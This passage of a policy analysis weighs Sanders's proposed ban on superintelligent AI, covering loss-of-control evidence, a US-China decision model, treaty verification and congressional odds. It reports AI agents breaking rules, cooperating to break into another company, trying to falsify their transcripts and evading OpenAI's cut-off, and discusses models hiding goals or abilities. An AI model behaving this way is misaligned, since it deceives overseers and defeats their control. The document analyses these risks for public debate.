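The scenario Sanders fears also requires AI to become good enough at research to build a superintelligence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested part of this ability in October 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, it asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had never seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

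If AI research continues to need close human supervision, people will limit the pace of progress, and recursive self-improvement will be slower than Sanders and Christiano fear. But neither case tested research ability, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Unreliability also offers little protection against smaller failures of control, since the July agents broke into another company despite their errors.

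### From present models to superintelligence

Known incidents show that today's models sometimes break rules to reach a goal and can cooperate to do it. They also show that developers do not always notice in time and that a fix can fail within days. But in these incidents the models were pursuing narrow aims, such as a better test score, and people were able to stop them. No one has shown that an existing model could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

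Getting from there to extinction takes two further assumptions: that AI will become far more capable than people, and that methods of control will fall behind as it does. The first looks more plausible than it did a year ago, though the mistakes AI agents still make are a reason to doubt it will happen very suddenly. The agents' attempts to falsify their transcripts and OpenAI's failure to cut off their messages give some support to the second. But these are weaknesses in particular methods of supervision, and researchers may develop better ones. People who think superintelligence would be uncontrollable have to rely mainly on theoretical arguments like MIRI's, while those who think good engineering will be enough are relying on experience with much weaker systems.

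A standard rule of probability shows why the same incident can leave the two sides far apart:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if the danger is not)

Suppose an incident is three times as likely in a world where AI will escape control as in one where it won't. Someone who thought the risk was 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, should move to 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. Someone who started at 0.1 percent should move only to about 0.3 percent. Both have treated the evidence correctly, but their estimates still differ by a factor of nearly fifty.

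The ratio is probably modest for the July incident. People who expect AI to be uncontrollable predicted that models would break rules to reach their goals. But a skeptic would also expect trouble when a company tells its models to hack, turns off their safeguards and leaves a way out. The cooperation among the agents is harder for the skeptic to explain, as is how quickly they got around OpenAI's attempt to cut them off.

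The evidence would be much stronger if agents escaped with every safeguard working, or kept running on outside computers after their developer had tried to shut them down. Amodei and Sacks would then both have to take Sanders's fear far more seriously. There would also be much less reason to expect slow progress if a model could invent and test better training methods without human help.

Sanders's supporters should worry less if companies logged every incident and the rate kept falling as models grew stronger, and if the newest models still needed people to direct and check their research, even with very large budgets. But good behavior alone cannot reassure someone who thinks a dangerous system would behave well until it was ready to act. A better test for that person would be to have one team of researchers train a hidden goal into a model and another team look for it. If the second team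 reliably found such goals in the most capable models, including those that do not write down their reasoning, developers would have direct evidence that they can detect a model's hidden goals.

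## Whether a US ban would work if other countries kept building

Even if superintelligence would escape human control, an American ban might not prevent it, because a developer in another country might build it instead. If the United States stops and China does not, the danger remains and the United States loses influence over it. Cappelletti calls this one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, said in July 2026 that America is "in an existential race with Communist China", in remarks available on Capitol Releases.

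Someone who shares all of Sanders's fears could still object to a US ban because other countries would keep building. If superintelligence is coming anyway, it may be better for the more careful country to build it first. The objection is weaker if being first doesn't help, or if China can be persuaded to stop too.

### The choice facing two countries

The table scores each outcome from the American point of view. The numbers are invented and serve only to rank the outcomes and show roughly how far apart they are. China's scores would be the mirror image.

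| | The builder keeps control | The builder loses control |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries stop | 3 | 3 |
| Only the United States builds | 4 | −10 |
| Only China builds | 0 | −10 |
| Both build | 1 | −10 |

If the builder keeps control of its AI, the United States does better by building, whatever China does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if China stops, and 1 instead of 0 if China builds. The same is true for China, so both build and get 1, although each would get 3 if both stopped. AI companies face the same dilemma with each other.

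Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, argues in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that nobody would win a race to build superintelligence if the builder lost control of it. He describes a superintelligence as "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else, rather than a weapon that a country could possess. A government that believed this would have no reason to build one, even if its rival did.

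Nobody knows which column is right, so a government has to weigh both. Let *p* be the chance that a builder loses control, and *q* the chance that China really stops if the United States does. With these scores, the United States does better to stop if

*q* > (1 − *p*) ÷ 13*p*

If *p* is 10 percent, the United States should stop only if it is at least 69 percent sure that China will too. If *p* is 20 percent, 31 percent is enough. If *p* is below about 7 percent, stopping is the worse choice even if China is certain to stop. So the more a superintelligence would endanger its builder, the less the two countries need to trust each other. Inspections help by giving each side a better reason to believe the other has stopped.

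The answer also depends on how bad Chinese control of a superintelligence would be. Someone who scored it at −8, almost as bad as losing control altogether, instead of 0 would need to be 80 percent sure that China would stop too in the case where 31 percent was enough. However, the formula leaves out the possibility that a race makes developers more careless, which would strengthen the case for stopping.

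### Sanders's answer

Sanders thinks the United States can change what China does. On 29 April 2026 he held a panel at the Capitol with two researchers from North American universities, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, and two researchers from China, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who joined online. He told them that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Xue, of Tsinghua University, acknowledged that the two countries are real rivals but wanted "safe zones" for cooperation on AI safety. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) describes the event as a break with the view, held in both parties, that AI is a race.

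Fox News reported criticism of Sanders for inviting two Chinese speakers with links to their country's science ministry. Those links are a reason not to treat the speakers as independent, but any agreement would need the Chinese government's consent, so it helps to talk to people the government listens to. Xue's institute publicized the event in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), which suggests that academics in China can at least discuss the danger openly.

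Two weeks later, Sanders asked Trump and Xi to make progress "towards a treaty to ban superintelligence", according to Sanders's office. The Act would make it official American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, work with allies and export controls.

The Act's ban would apply whether or not China agreed to anything, so American negotiators would already have given up the concession China might want most. Sanders could reply that going first would show good faith. A ban that took effect only when China passed a matching law would preserve the United States' bargaining power, but either country could then delay both bans.

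Export controls and treaties may also work against each other. The controls slow China down by denying it the best chips, and China wants them eased. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist whom Asia Times quoted before the September talks, expected "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" because the United States would not compromise on the controls. The United States could relax them in exchange for inspections, but that would give China more computing power just as the two countries were trying to limit its use.

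### What China wants and how far behind it is

China's government supports talks about AI but has not offered to stop building it. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the foreign ministry said the two countries should work together to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September the ministry's spokesman responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026), which also quotes Xi Jinping as saying that AI will "always remain under human control". Xi may have meant this as a goal or as a prediction. If it was a prediction, he does not share the belief that humans could lose control of AI, which would give China its own reason to stop.

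Trump and Xi met again in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. The dialogue is about AI in general, because "super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI and the White House said Xi had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

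An incident channel would be useful if a swarm of agents like OpenAI's in July broke into Chinese computers, because Beijing might otherwise take it for an American attack, but it would not limit what either country builds. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but The Standard reports that not much followed. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wrote that previous dialogues had failed but that this one could be different. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that the two sides exchange technical advice on shared risks such as cyberattacks, and advise against the kind of arms-control-style deal Sanders wants.

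Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies would otherwise have built the first superintelligence, and Chinese companies continued at their present pace, a ban that China didn't join would delay it by roughly 6 to 12 months. That is too short for the Act's purpose, although researchers might use the time well.

The delay could be longer because Chinese developers can learn from published American research and train their models on answers from American models. They would have less to copy if American AI stopped advancing. The delay could be shorter if American researchers moved abroad to continue their work, or if China saw a chance to take the lead and spent more.

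### How inspectors could check a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty of the kind Sanders wants, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would halt work toward superintelligence until it was safe to continue, which might take decades. The draft would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the Act's threshold for a pause. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors monitor. Smaller owners would be exempt from this rule because 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach the training limit.

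Inspectors would have to start by finding the chips. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's best AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, and it depends on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. The two companies' sales records would give inspectors a good idea of how many chips exist and who bought them. The records would not account for chips that smugglers had already moved or chips that China makes for itself. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count the Chinese chips.

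Large data centers are easier to find. A hundred thousand H100 chips use about 140 megawatts including cooling, as much as a small city, and satellite images can show the buildings and power lines. A thousand H100s use about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as 1,200 American homes, and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. They could still reach the Act's threshold in about 290 days. The resulting model would only be on the scale of the best models in 2024, but a country could also hide a larger project in a military base and refuse to let inspectors in.

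Inspectors would need to know what the chips in a declared data center were doing. They could compare the operators' logs with the electricity used, or attach devices that record how much data passes between chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, while answering customers' questions does not. But developers now do a lot of training by having a model attempt a task many times and learn from its successes. Most of that computing goes into generating the attempts, so this kind of training can look like ordinary customer use from outside.

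Better training methods would gradually weaken all these checks. Suppose researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,200 in four years, few enough to hide. The draft agreement therefore also bans research that leads toward superintelligence. The research ban would be the hardest part to enforce, because such research can start with ideas on a whiteboard, and inspectors would depend heavily on interviews, spies and informers.

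A treaty could probably catch a large secret project that began within the next few years, but confidence in it would fall as AI methods improved. Verification wouldn't have to be perfect, because by the earlier arithmetic, a country that saw a 20 percent chance of losing control could accept considerable doubt about its rival's compliance. The draft treaty's drafters think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they concede that the political will does not exist.

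### The comparison with nuclear arms control

Sanders's model for a deal is the one Ronald Reagan made with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Sanders told Cappelletti that Reagan understood he had to "work out a nuclear treaty that protected humanity" with a communist. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, and by 1991 their countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and kept a permanent watch outside one of its missile factories.

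This is good evidence that bitter rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology and let each other verify compliance. It also shows how much a shared belief matters. Two years before the treaty, Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", in effect accepting the right-hand column of the table. Trump and Xi have said nothing like that about superintelligence, and in September Trump called the fear of it a hoax.

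The treaty also required less than Sanders's proposal would. Each country gave up one class of missile and kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so cheating would have gained either side little. A country that secretly built a controllable superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage. Missiles are also large, belong to governments and have no customers, whereas private companies own most advanced AI and sell it to the public. Even so, the treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

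A permanent ban is more like the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but ran an enormous secret germ weapons program, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. Sanders's comparison with Reagan is therefore most useful as an argument for inspections, which the published summary of the Act by Sanders and Casar does not mention.

### Britain, Paris and the United Nations

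Britain has a bill similar to Sanders's. Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted it, calls a national ban "a first step toward an international agreement" (*UK ASI Draft Bill*). The House of Lords had already debated an international moratorium in January (Hansard 2026).

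More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek a treaty when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government refused, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it is exploring narrower national security measures. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* (Pinsent Masons) notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. A British ban would have some practical effect because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the work elsewhere.

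On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two leading countries, even a much stricter text would not answer the objection that China would keep building.

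On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The UN includes both the United States and China, but the Secretary-General cannot make either country accept a limit, and both can veto any Security Council resolution that would impose one.

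## Whether Congress could pass a pause or a ban

Congress almost certainly won't pass a ban while Donald Trump is president. The November elections made both houses friendlier to AI regulation, but the Democrats don't have enough votes to overcome a filibuster and are much further from the number needed to override a veto. Weaker bills have a reasonable chance of passing in 2027.

### The path to becoming law

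The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has not advanced since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Every unfinished bill lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders and Casar will then have to reintroduce the Act under a new number, and they can change its text.

The Commerce Committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who favors light regulation of AI, will have to hand that job to a Democrat, probably Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat. She might give the Act a hearing, but her record suggests she would prefer something milder. Her 2024 AI bill relied on voluntary standards. The majority leader can also bring a bill to the floor without the committee's approval.

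On the Senate floor, opponents can filibuster most bills by refusing to end debate. Ending debate takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can stop a bill that the majority supports, as Mesa explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*. The House has no filibuster and can pass a bill by simple majority. Once both houses have passed the same text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he does neither while Congress is in session, the bill becomes law without his signature. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each house.

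The table is based on every member voting. The Democrats' 56 senators include two independents, one of them Sanders. A few House races are still undecided.

| Stage | Votes needed | Democrats have | Votes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Passing the Senate | 51 | 56 | None |
| Passing the House | 218 | At least 260 | None |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
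| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | At least 260 | Up to 30 |

These are the smallest possible gaps, because they also assume that every Democrat supports the Act. Each Democratic senator who opposes it adds one to the number of Republicans Sanders needs, so ten would raise the number needed to end a filibuster from four to 14. In the House, the Act could still pass if about 40 Democrats voted no. But Casar's main base of support there is the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which he chairs. It has had fewer than 100 members, and some of them may not want a ban either.

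Stevenson points out in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* that even a large majority may not be enough to pass a bill. In 2009 the Democrats needed all 60 of their Senate votes to advance Barack Obama's health care law. Bill Clinton's health plan never reached a vote, although his party controlled both houses.

### Why the veto matters more than the filibuster

Whether the Act becomes law depends mostly on Trump, who in November was still rejecting "robust regulation". If he opposes it, Sanders will need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, which is a higher bar than the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. If Trump supports it, some Republican senators will probably follow him, and Sanders may need only a few.

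Abolishing the filibuster would therefore do little for Sanders before 2029. A majority of 51 senators can change how the Senate applies its rules, so the Democrats could abolish the filibuster even if five of them refused. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted to abolish it when he challenged Chuck Schumer for the party's Senate leadership. Schumer won on 1 December, the day before Sanders's speech, and hasn't committed to either keeping or abolishing the filibuster.

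Budget bills can pass the Senate with 51 votes, but strict rules limit them to spending and taxes, so a ban would not qualify. A heavy tax on large training runs might, and it would discourage those runs without making them illegal, but Trump would have to sign that too.

Sponsors often attach a measure to a bill that Congress feels it has to pass, such as the annual defense bill. The limits on American investment in Chinese AI became law that way in December 2025. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him for the only time in his first term. But the committees that write the defense bill try to keep out anything that might stop it from passing. They could probably accept a requirement to test AI models, but they are unlikely to accept a new Cabinet department and a halt to a major industry.

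An override is less far-fetched than it was a year ago. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, who studies relations between Congress and the president, told Stevenson that Trump was at about the weakest point of his two terms and that coalitions large enough for an override no longer looked inconceivable. Many Republicans would have to break with Trump, and they are more likely to do that over a modest bill than over this one.

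### What Sanders could do from his own committee

Sanders will probably chair the health and labor committee from January, but the committee can only hold hearings on the Act, not advance it. When he chaired it in 2023 and 2024, he used it to pressure executives. Howard Schultz of Starbucks agreed to testify in 2023 after Sanders scheduled a vote on a subpoena. In 2024, the head of a failing hospital company ignored a subpoena from the committee, and the full Senate voted unanimously to hold him in criminal contempt.

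With his committee's support, Sanders could make the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta testify under oath about how their models escaped and how long the companies took to notice. Their testimony might provide better evidence about loss of control than the companies have volunteered. The committee could also write bills on subjects within its jurisdiction, such as AI's effects on jobs or its possible use in designing viruses.

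He would have to compete for attention. Gioino reports that Jim Himes, who is due to lead the House Intelligence Committee, wants to pursue an investigation involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) reports that the administration worked to transfer hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to suppliers of the Chinese military. Democrats may prefer that issue to superintelligence because they can use it directly against Trump.

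### Whether voters asked for a ban

Sanders called the passage of 46 of 47 local measures against data centers an "unmistakable message." Three days after the election, *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) reported that 40 of 41 had passed, across ten states, and the count rose as more results came in. Such a lopsided result is hard to dismiss, but it comes from places where opponents were organized enough to get a measure on the ballot, so it cannot show how the rest of the country would have voted.

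National polls show wide opposition to data centers. According to Giella, Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area, and nearly half are strongly opposed. Some of them could still be happy for AI companies to build in another state. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 42 percent of registered voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on Election Day called limiting the construction of AI data centers very important or their most important issue.

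Many people also think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said too quickly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes another September poll, in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. These answers support slowing AI down, but they don't show whether people would prefer Amodei's waiting periods or Sanders's pause.

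Poll questions about human survival are closer to Sanders's argument. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In the Politico poll, about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk. These results support Sanders's claim that the public shares his fear, but neither question was about what the government should do.

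The most direct evidence on the ban is a late-October poll, reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The poll shows real support for Sanders's central demand, but that support may be weaker than it looks, partly because Trump had started calling all AI "super intelligence" a month earlier, so some voters may have had ordinary chatbots in mind. Opposing a product is also easier than accepting the consequences of outlawing it. A more demanding poll would ask whether people would still want a ban if China kept building superintelligent AI, or if the AI they use at work became less capable.

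### Whether AI decided the election

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the vote that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. An NBC exit poll cited by Gage seems to support the second view, with 56 percent of voters calling AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

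The exit poll shows that voters cared about the subject, but not that it changed many votes. People can name several major factors, and someone who has voted Democratic for thirty years can sincerely name this one without it having changed their vote. The question also combined AI with data centers, which affect electricity bills. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) takes the sensible middle position that AI probably mattered through issues that did decide votes, such as the economy, corruption and the feeling that government serves the wealthy.

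Worried voters also had little reason to choose Democrats on this issue. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Another 39 percent trusted neither party.

The campaign money may have affected Congress more than voters' opinions did. Of the $72.3 million that political groups focused on AI had spent by 6 November, $44.4 million came from groups worried about AI's dangers or the industry's power, and $27.9 million came from groups favoring lighter regulation. By Gage's count, two of the critical groups tried to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. The large national swing could have defeated some of them anyway, but politicians tend to notice when every targeted candidate loses. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less than they did before.

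The money behind the winners was not necessarily for a ban. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to a group that supports AI safety rules, and its chief executive opposes a general pause. The election gave Congress good reason to regulate AI, and Sanders can claim some credit for that, but he is wrong to treat votes about buildings as votes for his bill.

### Bills with better odds

Several proposals would ask less of the industry, and of Congress, than the Act does.

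| Proposal | Main requirement | Would it stop a company from training a stronger model? |
|---|---|---|
| The Act | No superintelligence; a pause until a new department has rules in place | Yes, from 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Casar's "skinny bill" | No uncontrolled recursive self-improvement | Only if AI does too much of the research |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal testing of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No |
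| FRONTIER Act | Audits and transparency reports | No |
| "Kill switch" bills | A way to shut a system down in an emergency | No |

Casar's idea is the closest to what Sanders wants. According to Reason, in an interview released on 11 November he proposed a short bill to prevent recursive self-improvement "until we have better control on the situation", and thought it might attract Republicans. Unlike the Act's permanent ban, this one would lift once that condition was met. Such a bill could work without a new department, and it would overlap with Amodei's proposed limit on how soon a new model may help to build the next. It would also target the step in Sanders's sequence that worries Christiano most.

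The bill would be hard to write because, like the Act's precursor clause, it would have to specify how much of the research AI may do. Under a loose rule, a company could comply by keeping one employee to approve whatever the AI proposed.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) a year before Sanders's bill. If it became law, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the threshold of Sanders's pause. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, developers would have to hand over whatever the department asked for, including a model's code, training data and weights. The department would check for signs of superintelligence and "scheming behavior",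 such as a model hiding its true abilities.

A company that released a model without taking part in the tests would pay at least $1 million a day. Over a year, that minimum comes to $365 million, or about 0.7 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. The bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, so one that did badly could still go on sale unless Congress acted again. Congress could base further action on a plan that the department would have to send it within 360 days, with recommendations on standards or licensing. The department would also have to prepare options for extreme cases, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

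This bill is a better first step than the Act for anyone unsure how dangerous AI is, because it would give the government evidence before any halt. It wouldn't satisfy Sanders, since companies could keep training and using stronger models internally. Despite its bipartisan sponsorship, the bill has not advanced. It went to the same Commerce Committee in September 2025, had gained only two cosponsors by June 2026, and will lapse along with Sanders's.

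The most likely starting point for a law is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Hashim suspects that Congress will pass something stronger in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and thinks Trump might sign it. He made that forecast hours after a landslide, and it may be too optimistic, but such a law would contain much of what the Act's new department is supposed to do after the pause. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

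Several lawmakers have proposed "kill switches", or emergency shutdown mechanisms for advanced systems, Giella reports. The idea is easy to explain and hard to oppose, but a switch helps only if the developer notices the problem in time and still controls the computers running the model. In July, Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. With better monitoring, a shutdown requirement would help against failures like that one, but it would do little against a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

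### Where the parties and the 2028 candidates stand

Democrats generally want heavier AI regulation than Republicans do, but both parties are divided on the issue, according to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026). *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that even before the election, lawmakers had struggled to agree on rules much less sweeping than the Act's.

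The Democrats' victory may make it harder for them to agree. Their new members from Kansas, Texas and South Carolina will answer to more conservative voters than Sanders does, and Irwin and colleagues expect this to fracture the party. Schumer has also been cautious. The AI plan he and three other senators published in 2024 recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on research and development and did not call for a pause.

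Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed proposals similar to Sanders's and is one of the few incoming senators known to be sympathetic. He is likely to support the Act, but because he replaces another Democrat, it will still need as many Republican votes as before.

Sanders has also been trying to influence the next presidential campaign. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said when he introduced the Act, according to Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Many already were, though few went as far as he did:

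- Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an order on 18 September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies and kill switches.
- Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, set out state measures the day before and conceded that states can do only so much about a global technology.
- Jon Ossoff, a senator from Georgia, wants inspectors in frontier developers' laboratories, legislation from Congress and an international AI treaty.
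- Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders introduced the Act.
- Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined Sanders in proposing the halt to new data centers.

*Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) describes the first three plans as responses to the industry's September warnings and to Trump's dismissal of them. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) names Illinois Governor J. B. Pritzker as another Democrat taking up AI safety. Ossoff's treaty is the closest of these plans to Sanders's international aims, but its inspections and oversight are closer to pacing than to a ban.

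Vice President JD Vance is the clearest Republican opponent. He thinks heavy regulation would help China and let the largest AI companies shut out smaller ones. When those companies' executives asked for oversight in September, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse", according to Stokel-Walker. He has also said that AI "will never replace human beings". Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, is more open to regulation and has proposed state rules for AI. Hawley's bill shows that some Republicans take loss of control seriously, but neither his bill nor DeSantis's proposal amounts to support for Sanders's ban.

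Unless Trump changes his mind, no president will sign a ban before his term ends on 20 January 2029, more than two years after Sanders's speech. Christiano estimates that AI could be automating AI research before then, so the development Sanders most wants to prevent may already have happened.
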